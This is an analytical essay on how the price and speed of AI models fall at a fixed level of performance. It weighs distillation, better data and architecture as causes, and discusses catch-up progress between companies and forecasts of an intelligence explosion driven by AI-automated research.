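Reasoning settings now offer a similar choice within one model. GPT-6 Astra scores 52 on Artificial Analysis' index at its medium setting and takes 6.6 minutes per task. At the highest setting it scores 57 and takes 19.2 minutes, mainly because it writes three times as many tokens.

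A large model can be faster than a small one with similar performance. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Anthropic* listed Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic's small model, with a score of 36 on its highest setting and a time of 14.8 minutes per task. The much larger Claude Opus 5.5 scored 35 on its lowest setting and took 3.1 minutes. Haiku cost 41 cents per task, while Opus cost 98 cents.

### Fewer tokens for the same score

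During 2026, some developers made their flagship models finish tasks sooner by having them generate fewer tokens. GPT-6 Astra at medium effort used 18.2 million output tokens to complete the index. Claude Fable 5.1, released in the same month, used about 110 million at its second-highest setting and scored two points lower. Companies divide text into tokens differently, so the sixfold difference is approximate. Astra also took about a third as long per task, 6.6 minutes compared with 19.2, even though it generated fewer tokens per second.

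Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Astra used fewer output tokens than almost every other model near the frontier. Using fewer tokens can partly offset or even outweigh a higher price per token. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that Astra matched Fable 5.1 on the index used at the time for about 40% of the cost per task, although both models had the same price per token.

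OpenAI charged 2.5 times as much per token for Astra as for its previous flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, but Astra was faster at long tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that in simulations on OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark in which models operate a computer, Astra scored 72.6% at about 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% at about 75 minutes for Sol.

### The price of a given level of performance

List prices are also a poor guide to what a given capability costs. Du sorted models into price tiers and found that prices halved every 1.10 years in the cheapest tier and every 1.55 years in the middle one, which means they fell by factors of 1.9 and 1.6 a year. Prices in the most expensive tier showed almost no trend. Sorting by price hides part of the decline, because a model that becomes much cheaper drops into a lower tier.

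Companies often release a better model at the old price, so the cost of a given level of performance falls even when list prices don't change. A better measure than list price is the price at fixed performance, which is the lowest price on a given date for a model that reaches a given benchmark score. GPT-4 cost $30 per million input tokens in March 2023. In February 2025, Gemini 2.0 Flash cost $0.10 and scored twice as high on GPQA. The price had fallen by a factor of 300 in 23 months, or a factor of about 20 per year.

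In March 2025, Epoch AI published an early estimate of price declines across several benchmarks. Its *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) summarises the estimate as a more than tenfold fall in the price per token at equal performance. The declines ranged from about 10 to 1,000 times a year, depending on the task and the score.

The most careful estimate so far is lower. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) calculated what it cost to run whole benchmarks. They took token prices from archived copies of Artificial Analysis' website, from April 2024 to November 2025, using the cheapest provider of each model. They multiplied these prices by the number of tokens each model had used in Epoch AI's tests. This gave 138 prices for 93 models on GPQA, but only 21 prices on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair.

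They fitted this equation to each benchmark:

log(cost of benchmark) = b₀ + b₁ × logit(score) + b₂ × time + error

The logit of a score s is ln(s ÷ (1 − s)). It stretches the scale near 100%, so that going from 90% to 95% counts about as much as going from 50% to 68%. b₂ measures how the cost changes over time for models with the same score. A value of −1.67 per year, for example, means the cost falls by a factor of e^1.67, or 5.3, each year.

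The main results leave out any model that an earlier one had already beaten on both score and cost. The remaining models are the ones that a buyer interested only in that benchmark might choose. The table shows how many times cheaper a given score became each year:

| Benchmark | Best-value models | 90% confidence interval | All models | Best-value open models | Open models, after hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
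| GPQA Diamond | 5.3 | 2.4–11.5 | 3.8 | 4.6 | 3.2 |
| AIME practice problems | 11.7 | 5.3–25.9 | 7.0 | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7 | 0.7–32.2 | 1.6 | – | – |

Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the price falls by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, which means it halves every four to five months. The result for software is uncertain enough to be consistent with no decline.

The last two columns are an attempt to isolate technical progress. Anyone can run an open model, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of the chips, and a fall in that price is unlikely to come from shrinking profit margins. The researchers then divided the yearly fall in price by the yearly improvement in hardware, which left a fall of about 3 times a year. They attribute this to better methods in a broad sense, including better training data, mixture-of-experts models and distillation.

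For GPQA, the full calculation is:

5.3 ≈ 1.15 (competition) × 1.43 (hardware) × 3.2 (better methods)

On the AIME problems, competition accounts for a factor of 2.5 instead of 1.15, while the other two factors are almost the same. Such a large difference suggests that the estimate for competition is unreliable.

The hardware factor is also slightly too high. The researchers treated a 30% yearly improvement as a 30% fall in cost, which gives 1 ÷ 0.7 = 1.43. But the title of their source refers to 30% more performance per dollar, which gives 1.3. With that value, better methods would account for a factor of about 3.5 a year.

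A more serious problem is that the result depends on which open models are included. Across all open models, the cost of a given GPQA score fell by a factor of only 1.2 a year, and after the hardware adjustment it did not fall. Gundlach and colleagues reasonably suggest that developers design many models for other goals, such as speed or different tasks. But selecting only models that improve on earlier ones also makes progress look faster. The factor of 3 is best understood as the rate of progress among the top open models.

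### Why the estimates differ

Gundlach and colleagues give three reasons for their lower figures. First, they measured the cost of completing a benchmark, whereas Epoch AI measured the price per token. If the price per token falls to a tenth but the new model generates five times as many tokens, the cost of the task only halves. The difference matters most for reasoning models.

Second, their data begin in April 2024. Epoch AI's begin a year earlier and include the period just after GPT-4, when prices may have fallen unusually fast. Third, they had almost ten times as many models per benchmark, so a single cheap release had less influence on the trend.

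The estimated rate depends as much on the choice of score as on the method. When the researchers grouped models by GPQA score, the cost fell by a factor of 31 per year in the highest group and only 1.7 in the lowest. They think distillation and mixture-of-experts designs may have helped the more capable models more. This comparison doesn't show whether distillation explains much of the overall trend.

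The 31-fold figure may exaggerate the yearly fall in price because it extrapolates from a short, steep drop. No model in Epoch AI's data scored above 62% on GPQA before December 2024, so the highest-scoring group probably covers about a year or less. A tenfold fall in eight months, for example, counts as 31-fold a year, even if the price hardly changes in the next four months. The first model to reach a new level is also often inefficient, which allows large early savings that later models can't repeat.

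*Cost-of-Pass*, by Erol and colleagues, found similar differences between tasks. It measured the expected cost of a correct answer, which is the cost of one attempt divided by the chance that it succeeds. On complex quantitative problems, this cost roughly halved every few months. According to Gundlach and colleagues, the cost fell by a factor of 24.5 a year on one set of mathematics problems and 3.2 a year on AIME 2024.

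For most purposes, the best available estimate is that reaching a score models have already achieved becomes 5 to 10 times cheaper each year. Figures in the hundreds apply to particular scores over short periods, and they are based on the price per token rather than per finished task.

### The rising cost of the best models

Users who always want the best available model have not seen their costs fall. Gundlach and colleagues also tracked the cost of running whichever model held the record on each of their three benchmarks, and found that it rose by 3 to 18 times a year. The two trends are compatible. If the price of computation falls tenfold but the next improvement requires a hundred times as much computation, the best result costs ten times as much as before.

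Some of the apparent progress in AI comes from spending more on each answer. Among the best-value models, GPQA scores improved by 1.30 logits a year, but by only 0.68 with the cost held constant. A model that starts at 50% would reach 79% after a year at the first rate and 66% at the second. Higher spending explained much less of the progress on the other two benchmarks. The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning helped more there, since it can improve a model without making each answer more expensive.

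The range of 3 to 18 comes from only five to seven record-holding models per benchmark, and the period it covers includes the one-time shift to reasoning models. Meanwhile, the cost of top results has continued to rise. In June 2026, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much* reported that a full run of Artificial Analysis' index cost $4,970 with Opus 4.8 and $9,940 with Claude Fable 5, which scored 5.7% higher. Fable 5.1 cost 20% more per task than Fable 5, according to Artificial Analysis (2026), even though Anthropic had cut the price of reading cached input by 75%.

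The release of Fable 5.2 in November shows both trends at once. These are Artificial Analysis' figures for the two versions:

| Model and setting | Index score | Cost per task | Minutes per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1, second-highest | 50 | $10.85 | 19.2 |
| Fable 5.1, highest | 49 | $12.99 | 21.8 |
| Fable 5.2, lowest | 54 | $3.10 | 5.5 |
| Fable 5.2, third-highest | 62 | $9.08 | 15.1 |
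| Fable 5.2, highest | 65 | $26.54 | 41.8 |

Anthropic cut the price per token by a fifth. At its lowest setting, the new version beat the old one's best score for less than a third of the cost and in less than a third of the time. At its highest setting, it cost twice as much per task as the old version and took nearly twice as long. Raising the new version's index score from 62 to its best result, 65, nearly tripled both the cost and the time.

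### Cheaper models that match a recent flagship

Companies now often match their own flagship with a cheaper model within months. Anthropic did so with Claude Opus 5, which costs half as much per token as Fable 5. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, Opus 5 scored 61 on the index at the time, compared with 60 for Fable 5, and cost $2.03 per task instead of $2.75. The cost per task was only 26% lower despite the halved token price, so Opus 5 probably used more tokens. On CursorBench, a programming test, the two models scored 70% and 70.5%, and Opus 5 cost less than half as much.

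The match was incomplete. The same article reports that Opus 5 made false statements more often and was worse at recalling facts, as one would expect of a smaller model. It also warns that current benchmarks may miss some differences between the two models.

Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that Google's Gemini 4 Neon, at its highest setting, scored slightly higher than its sister model Gemini 4 Carbon at about 17% lower cost per task. One setting lower, Neon equalled Carbon's score of 60 for $3.74 instead of $7.76, and took 15 minutes instead of 33.

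Users who can accept a somewhat weaker model can save more. In a chart that Willison described, an updated version of DeepSeek V4 Flash from the summer of 2026 scored 50 on the index then in use, at about 2.8 cents per task. Fable 5 scored ten points more and cost about a hundred times as much. This fits what Gundlach and colleagues observed in November 2025, when open models offered most of the best value at low and medium cost while closed models achieved the highest scores.

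Comparisons across companies can make the decline look steeper. According to Artificial Analysis, Neon's lowest setting scored 44 in November 2026, taking 3.8 minutes and costing 75 cents per task. Claude Opus 5, a few months older, had the same score on its highest setting, but took 24.6 minutes and cost $11.82 per task. Taken at face value, these figures imply that the same performance had become 16 times cheaper and more than 6 times faster.

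But the highest setting of Opus 5 was poor value even when it was new. On Vibe Code Bench, a programming benchmark, Opus 5 scored 89.8% on its "high" setting and 88.4% on its highest setting, which costs more, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*. A fairer starting point is Fable 5.1 on its medium setting, which scored 43 for $5.56 and took 9.6 minutes. Eleven weeks later, Neon was about 7 times cheaper and 2.5 times faster than that.

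## Does distillation explain the falling price of a given capability?

Cheaper models now often match flagships that are only months old. Distillation is an obvious possible cause, because developers can use a newly trained flagship to teach smaller models. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes (2026) argues that distillation is the main cause.

### Byrnes's argument

Gundlach and colleagues estimated that better methods make a given benchmark score about three times cheaper each year. Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who writes that he is no expert on training language models, explains this figure roughly as follows:

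1. The best models keep improving.
2. Developers distil each new generation into smaller models.
3. A better teacher produces a better student of the same size.
4. Small models therefore keep reaching scores that only larger, more expensive models could reach before.

Byrnes also doubts that some other improvements could sustain such a decline. He thinks that, apart from the switch to well-tuned transformers, changes to the core learning algorithm have made training less than ten times as efficient since 2018, or about 30% a year. Quantisation, speculative decoding and similar techniques can save a lot, but only up to a limit, because nobody can store a weight in less than one bit or use more than 100% of a chip.

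This does not rule out every alternative, because the tenfold figure is about the cost of training, and a change that saves little in training can save more when the model runs. For example, Byrnes attributes a two- or threefold saving in training to mixture-of-experts designs, but Qwen3-Next, which uses such a design, does about a tenth as much arithmetic per token as the dense model it outperforms.

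### One gain or a continuing one?

A reader of the post objected that distillation should lower prices only once, unless the method improves. On this view, small models suddenly improve when developers first adopt distillation, and after that they improve only as fast as the large ones. The gap between Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro, for instance, is presumably about the same as the gap between the 2.5 versions.

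Byrnes replied that a student of fixed size still improves whenever its teacher does. One developer might distil an older Claude Opus model into 100 billion parameters, and another might distil a newer, better one into 40 billion. If the better teacher makes up for the smaller size, the two students get the same scores, and the second costs less to run. The reader accepted that a fixed-size student would improve, but attributed the gain largely to better data.

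A numerical example shows how this works. Suppose that a student's score equals its teacher's score minus a penalty that depends only on the student's size. The penalty is 5 points at 100 billion parameters and grows by 5 points each time the size halves. The best model gains 5 points a year, and running a model costs $2 per million tokens for every 100 billion parameters. A customer needs a score of 55:

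| Year | Best model | Student, 100 billion | Student, 50 billion | Student, 25 billion | Student, 12.5 billion | Lowest price for a score of 55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 55 | 50 | 45 | 40 | $2.00 |
| 1 | 65 | 60 | 55 | 50 | 45 | $1.00 |
| 2 | 70 | 65 | 60 | 55 | 50 | $0.50 |
| 3 | 75 | 70 | 65 | 60 | 55 | $0.25 |

The price of a given capability halves every year, even though the distillation method never improves and each student model stays the same number of points behind its teacher.

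The example assumes that the penalty stays the same as the teacher improves, which the capacity gap makes doubtful. If the penalties all grew by 2.5 points a year, the price would halve only every two years, and if they grew by 5 points a year, it would not fall at all. In the earlier calculation from the distillation scaling law, better teachers helped the 1-billion-parameter student only slightly, and beyond a certain point not at all. The law may understate what students gain from a teacher's written reasoning, but a small model cannot improve indefinitely just because its teacher does.

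Even if the penalty is constant, the example doesn't show how much of the decline is due to distillation, because that depends on how fast small models would have improved without a teacher. Suppose that in year 0, ordinary training gives a model of each size 10 points less than distillation. If ordinary small models also gain 5 points a year, because better data and methods help them directly, a score of 55 costs $8 in year 0 without distillation, and this price also halves every year. Distillation then cuts the price to a quarter at any date but doesn't change how fast it falls. If ordinary small models gain only 2 points a year, the price without distillation falls by a factor of 1.3 a year, and distillation accounts for the remaining factor of 1.5.

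So Byrnes is right that an unchanging method can keep lowering prices, but his conclusion also assumes that small models would have improved much more slowly without distillation. The experiments by DeepSeek and Alibaba, in which distillation beat reinforcement learning on small models, give this assumption some support. But they compare the two methods at a single date, and the assumption is about how fast each would have improved over several years.

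### Better data, reinforcement learning and architecture

The figure of 3 times a year can't settle the question, because Gundlach and colleagues count distillation together with the rival causes.

An earlier analysis by the same group (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues) separated the number of active parameters a model needs for a given quality from the cost of running each parameter. Distillation reduces the number of parameters, while techniques such as speculative decoding reduce the cost of each. Among high-quality models, the cost per parameter fell relatively slowly, which suggests that most of their price decline came from needing fewer parameters. But mixture-of-experts designs also reduce the number of active parameters, as does training a small model on far more text than is efficient, which Meta did with Llama 3 8B.

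In the newer study, many of the best-value open models at moderate and high cost were mixture-of-experts models. Dense models seemed to stop improving at a GPQA score of about 60%. The study cautions against attributing this to architecture alone, because the mixture-of-experts models were often newer and may also have had better data and training.

Older changes in architecture are a less likely explanation. MIT FutureTech's *Linkpost on the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* reports that most of the innovations the group tested raised training efficiency less than tenfold in total. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), most of the measured gains came from replacing an older type of network with the transformer and from better balancing model size and training text. Developers had made both changes before April 2024, when the price data begin.

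**Reinforcement learning** can raise a model's score without making it larger. It may partly explain why the price of a given score fell faster on competition mathematics than on GPQA. Its effect is hard to separate from that of distillation, because developers often use reinforcement learning to create an ability in a large model and then use distillation to pass it on to small ones.

**Better data.** Epoch AI thinks better data may account for most of the recent gains in training efficiency. Developers have moved from raw web pages to filtered and often machine-written text aimed at the tasks they care about, and OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data. But stronger models wrote some of that text, so better data overlaps with distillation. An estimate that credited half of progress to each would depend mostly on how the estimator classified such text.

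Distillation can have a large effect in individual cases. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, a student of the early language model BERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 40% fewer parameters and took about 3% as much compute to train. But some studies that tried to exclude distilled models still found very fast progress. Those studies measured training compute rather than the price of running a model, and developers don't always disclose which models they distilled. Still, distillation seems unlikely to be the whole explanation.

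### An experiment that would separate the causes

A large developer could measure each cause by training small models of the same size that differ in one respect at a time:

| Run | Data and reinforcement learning | Architecture | Teacher | What it would measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2024 | 2024 | None | Starting point |
| B | 2024 | 2024 | Best of 2024 | Over A: the single gain from adopting distillation |
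| C | 2024 | 2024 | Best of 2026 | Over B: the continuing gain from a better teacher |
| D | 2026 | 2024 | None | Over A: better data and reinforcement learning |
| E | 2026 | 2026 | None | Over D: better architecture |
| F | 2026 | 2026 | Best of 2026 | Over E: what distillation adds to a modern small model |

If Byrnes's explanation is right, C should be much better than B, and E only slightly better than A. If the two gains were equal, small models would have improved just as quickly without teachers.

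The developer would have to repeat the runs at several sizes to find the smallest model that reaches a given score, and then calculate what that model costs to run. The tests should use new questions, so nobody could have trained on them. The hardest part would be keeping the runs without a teacher free of text written by other models, which is now common in training data.

A public competition already does part of this for training. Participants try to train a model the size of GPT-2 Small to a fixed loss on a fixed collection of text as quickly as possible, so neither data nor model size can explain the gains. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach, 2026) found that the results fit the computation needed falling by a factor of about 1.6 a year. Adding a rough estimate for better data and better use of it raised this to 2.2. These figures measure the computation needed to train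 a model of fixed size, so they do not show how quickly a smaller model can replace a larger one. A similar competition with a fixed running cost and a choice of teacher models would be more informative.

### Catching up and moving the frontier

Distillation helps developers reproduce a capability that some model already has. Catch-up progress is the rate at which the compute needed for an existing capability falls. This rate determines how soon other companies, and eventually individuals, can afford to do what only a leading company could do before. Frontier progress is the rate at which better methods let developers reach capabilities that no model has had.

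The two rates can be very different. Epoch AI notes that if the largest existing model took 10²⁵ operations to train, distillation can produce a similar model with less compute, but does not let a developer spend 10²⁵ operations and get a more capable one. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) found a similar divide in data on 809 models released from 2022 to 2025. At the frontier, greater training compute explained 80–90% of the differences in performance. Among less capable models, better techniques mattered much more and substantially reduced the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance.

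The highest prominent estimate of catch-up progress comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). MIRI, a research institute concerned with the risks of advanced AI, used Epoch AI's estimates of training compute and Artificial Analysis' index of benchmark scores. The method has four steps:

1. Choose an index score, such as 30.
2. Find the first model that reached it, and every later model that reached it with less training compute than any before.
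3. Fit a line to the logarithm of these models' training compute against their release dates. The slope gives the yearly reduction in compute.
4. Repeat this for other scores and combine the slopes.

A weighted average of the slopes gives a nearly 60-fold reduction per year, while the median slope gives 16-fold. The author expected a 20-fold reduction the following year, with an 80% chance that the true figure would lie between 2 and 200.

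The average depends heavily on a few steep slopes. For a score of 45, the fitted line falls by a factor of 30,000 a year, although the data cover less than seven months. Leaving out that score reduces the weighted average from 57 to about 25.

One critic objected that the result depended on two inefficient models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, whose developers are widely believed to have used a lot of compute to make up for weaker methods. If such a model is the first to reach a score, the next ones look like a huge advance even if they only use ordinary methods. When the author repeated the analysis without the two models, the average fell to 44 and the median stayed at 16, and the critic accepted that the objection had been wrong as stated. The critic still thought the estimate was too high, partly because newer models are more closely tuned to benchmarks and partly because reasoning models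 save training compute by using more compute for each answer. Both sides agreed that catch-up is faster than 3 times a year.

The median is therefore a better guide than the headline figure. Epoch AI's best guess for progress in training is even lower, at a factor of about 10 per year, with a range of 2 to 50.

These figures measure the compute used to train a model rather than to run it, so none of them is a rate of decline in price. They also usually leave out the compute used to train the teacher, and so understate what it takes to develop a distilled model. MIRI's author checked the estimate against two of Alibaba's models. Qwen3-30B-A3B, released seven and a half months after the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, outperformed it with about a tenth of the training compute. But the newer model is one of six students that Alibaba distilled from larger Qwen3 models. The largest of these teachers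 uses 22 billion parameters per token, compared with the student's 3 billion, so training it on the same amount of text takes about seven times as much compute. Counting all of the teacher's compute would cancel most of the tenfold saving. If it is divided equally among the six students, a saving of between four and five times remains.

### What would happen if frontier training stopped?

If small models improve because their teachers do, a halt in frontier training would eventually remove that source of progress. In the numerical example, the best model would stay at 75 after year 3, and the price of a score of 55 would stay at 25 cents.

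In practice, the decline would probably slow rather than stop. Developers have not yet extracted all they could from existing teacher models. DeepSeek's R1 students, for example, learned from only 800,000 samples. Developers could also improve small models through reinforcement learning, human-written data and better architectures. If these added 2 points a year in the example, the price would keep falling by a factor of about 1.3 a year instead of 2.

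According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher is unlikely to keep the same broad range of capabilities. To surpass the last frontier model, small models would need methods that go beyond imitation, such as reinforcement learning. A halt would thus affect the frontier first and the spread of existing capabilities later.

### How far rivals can catch up

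A company can also distil from a competitor's model, using the text the model returns to customers. This matters most to companies with little compute. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined.

Epoch AI compares three ways a company could make up for having less compute than the leaders. The company could invent better methods, but the leaders also have excellent researchers and can run more experiments. It could copy the leaders' methods, but they can copy from it too, especially if it publishes its models. Training on the leaders' outputs is the most promising of the three, because it helps companies that are behind much more than those in front.

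Several developers may be doing this already. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of distilling from Claude's outputs. It alleges that MiniMax had at least 10 million exchanges with Claude. At about 10,000 tokens each, that would be 100 billion tokens, roughly 25 times as much text as DeepSeek used to train its R1 students. This could noticeably improve the later stages of a model's training, but we cannot tell from the amount of text alone how much MiniMax's models gained.

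Epoch AI's evidence on the size of the benefit is indirect:

- R1's students reached their GPQA scores with several times less pretraining compute than ordinary models would have needed, and their scores on MATH, a set of competition problems, with orders of magnitude less.
- Olmo 3, an open model whose training included distillation, outperformed the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens. Other improvements contributed too, so this is an upper limit for distillation.
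- People who compared answers from GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-5 mini preferred GPT-5 only about 56% of the time, but the small model does much worse on some benchmarks.

From this, Epoch AI guesses that distillation could reduce the compute a follower needs severalfold across a broad range of tasks, but probably not tenfold. If distillation made each unit of compute as effective as four, a tenfold compute disadvantage would shrink to 2.5-fold.

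The saving from distillation varies greatly between tasks. R1 scored 97.3% on MATH and 71.5% on GPQA. Its 32-billion-parameter student scored 3 points lower on MATH and 9 points lower on GPQA, while the 1.5-billion-parameter student scored 13 and 38 points lower. A rival that looks level with the leader in mathematics may therefore be well behind in subjects that need more knowledge.

Followers also face obstacles unrelated to how well students learn. A leader can keep its strongest model for internal use or for selected customers. It can also distil that model into its own small ones, using the full probabilities that outsiders do not see. A follower cannot start until the leader's model is available, and Epoch AI notes that a new training run might take three months, during which the leader moves on. The follower also needs its own reinforcement learning to make a model reason well in many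 settings, and it needs compute for experiments. MiniMax and Zhipu AI spend much more on experiments than on their final training runs.

Distillation can therefore keep a well-run follower fairly close to the leaders as long as those leaders sell access to their best models. The follower would need better methods of its own or more compute to overtake them.

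## How do faster models enter forecasts of AI progress?

If AI systems take over AI research, its pace will depend partly on how fast and cheap they are to run. Forecasters disagree about how much this matters. Many also describe progress with a single quantity, effective compute, which can make it hard to see what a faster model contributes.

### Effective compute

Effective compute is the computing power that would be needed to reach the same performance with older methods. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* calculates it by adjusting the physical number of operations for algorithmic progress. If a developer trains a model with 10²⁶ operations, using methods that need a quarter of the compute that older methods did, the model's effective compute is 4 × 10²⁶ operations.

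Forecasters have for years converted expected algorithmic progress into extra compute. According to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Ajeya Cotra's report on "biological anchors" did this after estimating how much compute it would take to train transformative AI, and arrived at a median date of 2050.

Effective compute normally refers to training, so methods that only make a finished model faster to run do not increase it. Quantising a model to 4 bits may double its speed, but it does not reduce the compute already spent on training or make the model more capable.

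A method that reduces the compute needed to train a model usually also reduces the compute needed to run it, though often by less. Suppose a new method reaches the same score with a quarter of the training compute. If the model has half as many parameters and trains on half as many tokens, running it takes half as much compute per token. If the whole saving comes from using fewer parameters, running it takes a quarter as much. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) uses this range, a gain of 2 to 4 times in running efficiency for a fourfold gain in training efficiency.

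### Counting one gain twice

A developer with a training method ten times as efficient can train the old model with a tenth of the compute or use the same compute to train a better one. The better model would be about as large as the old one and cost about as much to run, so a forecast that includes both a tenfold rise in effective compute and ten times as many copies of the better model counts the same gain twice.

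A similar mistake is easy to make with price trends. The price of achieving a given GPQA score fell by a factor of about 5.3 a year, which already includes the effects of better chips, smaller models and lower precision. Multiplying that by a further 1.43 for better hardware would count the hardware twice and give an inflated factor of 7.6.

A forecast can also count the speed-up from AI assistance twice. Ryan Greenblatt gives an example in Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*. Suppose AI goes from the level of a median employee at an AI company to the level of its best researchers in one year, while AI assistance makes progress three times as fast as usual. The gap between those levels is then worth three years of ordinary progress. If full automation later brings five years of ordinary progress in a single year, AI will improve by 5 ÷ 3, or about 1.7, such gaps,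 rather than the five that a forecaster would predict after forgetting the earlier assistance.

### From a faster model to a better one

A model that runs faster or needs less computation can speed up AI research in several ways. If each copy needs less computation, the same chips can run more copies. A model that generates tokens faster can finish a chain of dependent steps sooner, or reason for longer in the same time. GPT-6 Astra takes about three times as long per task at its highest setting as at its medium one, so a version three times as fast could work at the highest setting in roughly the time the medium setting takes now.

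Finally, a faster model makes it easier to train the next one. In reinforcement learning, the model writes out its attempts at each problem, and models also write much of the synthetic training data. If a training run has 1,000 rounds and each has to wait for a 30,000-token attempt, the waiting takes 5.3 days at 65 tokens a second and 2.1 days at 2.5 times that speed. Extra chips would allow more attempts in each round but would not shorten the rounds.

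GPT-5 may be an example of this effect. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that GPT-5 was the first GPT model whose final training run used less compute than its predecessor's. Until about September 2024, most developers used 100 times as much compute on pretraining as on post-training, which includes reinforcement learning. New methods for training reasoning models then made post-training so effective that a model could reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining. In Epoch AI's illustration, a developer could cut pretraining from $200 million to $20 million while keeping post-training at $2 million.

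OpenAI could have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. But a larger model takes more time and compute to run in the practice environments, and competitors were close behind. Epoch AI therefore thinks OpenAI did as much post-training as it could on a smaller model.

This account is an informed guess, because OpenAI has not disclosed the figures. The estimate of a tenfold saving is based on limited data, and the saving varies between benchmarks. The estimate also excludes experiments, while OpenAI's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Speed was one constraint, but OpenAI also needed good practice problems and time to test the methods.

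The saving was probably temporary as well. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, the cost of post-training would rise from $2 million to $200 million in eight months, matching that of the original pretraining. For this reason, Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to take more compute than GPT-4.5.

### Greenblatt's conversion

Greenblatt tries to translate effective compute into a workforce. He guesses that better software will raise effective compute about a million-fold, or six tenfold steps, in the first year after AI fully automates AI research. Each step gives three times as many copies, 1.25 times the speed and an increase in ability of about 1.2 standard deviations within a profession. (One standard deviation takes a person from the middle of a profession to the 84th percentile.)

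He starts with 20,000 copies that work 50 times as fast as a person and are about as good as the tenth-best human AI researcher. The table applies his factors six times:

| Tenfold steps | Copies | Speed relative to a person | Equivalent number of workers | Gain in ability (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20,000 | 50 | 1 million | – |
| 1 | 60,000 | 63 | 3.8 million | 1.2 |
| 2 | 180,000 | 78 | 14 million | 2.4 |
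| 3 | 540,000 | 98 | 53 million | 3.6 |
| 4 | 1.6 million | 122 | 198 million | 4.8 |
| 5 | 4.9 million | 153 | 742 million | 6.0 |
| 6 | 14.6 million | 191 | 2.8 billion | 7.2 |

Greenblatt rounds the result to 20 million copies at 200 times human speed, equivalent to 4 billion workers. Speed contributes little to the increase, growing less than fourfold over the six steps while the number of copies grows 729-fold.

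Some evidence supports the figure for ability. GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 by an average of 1.2 standard deviations on five exams, with a range of 0.5 to 1.9, and Greenblatt estimates that GPT-4 had 10 to 30 times the effective compute. That gives 0.8 to 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase in effective compute. Comparisons with human brain size and with the Go program AlphaGo Zero suggest higher figures, from 2 to 6. But all these data come from within or near the human range, and the forecast extends far beyond it.

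The split between copies and speed is more speculative, as Greenblatt acknowledges, and developers could choose a different one. Flagship models at their standard settings are about as fast as they were in 2023, so developers have so far used almost none of their gains to increase serial speed.

Most of the speed in the table comes from the starting value of 50, which is the product of four guesses:

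- 3 for working at all hours without getting tired;
- 5 for faster thinking;
- 2 for better coordination;
- 2 for adjusting the amount of reasoning to the problem, or handing work to a cheaper and faster model.

The product is 60, which Greenblatt rounds down. The factor for working hours is reasonable, since it corresponds to a 56-hour week for the human researcher. Only the second and fourth factors, which multiply to 10, depend on how fast models run. Fast mode and Cerebras chips show that developers could raise the second factor, but each copy would then cost more, so they could afford fewer copies.

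The fourth factor already includes the use of smaller, faster variants, so a forecast should not add a gain for distillation to the 50. Errors in the guesses also multiply. If each of the four were 30% lower, the product would be 14 instead of 60.

### The Forethought model

Greenblatt takes the six steps as given, whereas Davidson and Houlden's model, which the research organisation Forethought published in 2025, estimates how much progress is plausible. It simulates a "software intelligence explosion" with a constant number of chips. AI systems that do research improve AI software, which gives the company more and better AI researchers, and the cycle repeats.

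The simulation starts when a company can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI copies that think 30 times as fast. Three parameters largely determine what happens next:

| Parameter | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Returns to research, r | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the limits of software, in years of recent progress | 6 | 11 | 16 |

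The second parameter, r, is the number of times software doubles when total research effort doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. The third parameter is how much software can improve before it reaches the limit of its efficiency. Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so 11 years of progress correspond to eleven tenfold improvements.

Each doubling of software takes longer or shorter than the one before by this factor:

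2^(p × (1 ÷ r − 1))

Here p measures how much the pace of progress rises when more researchers work in parallel, and its median is 0.3. Davidson and Houlden assume that software recently doubled every three months. An initial eightfold speed-up cuts the doubling time to about 11 days. With r at 1.2, each doubling then takes about 3% less time than the last, and with r at 0.6 it takes 15% more. The model also lowers r steadily as software approaches its limits, so every explosion eventually ends.

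Davidson and Houlden ran the simulation many times with random values from these ranges. In 57% of the runs, software alone produced at least three years of overall AI progress within one year, and in 18% it produced at least ten. They attribute half of recent progress to software and half to additional compute, so producing three years of overall progress from software alone takes six years' worth of software progress. They advise readers not to trust the exact numbers.

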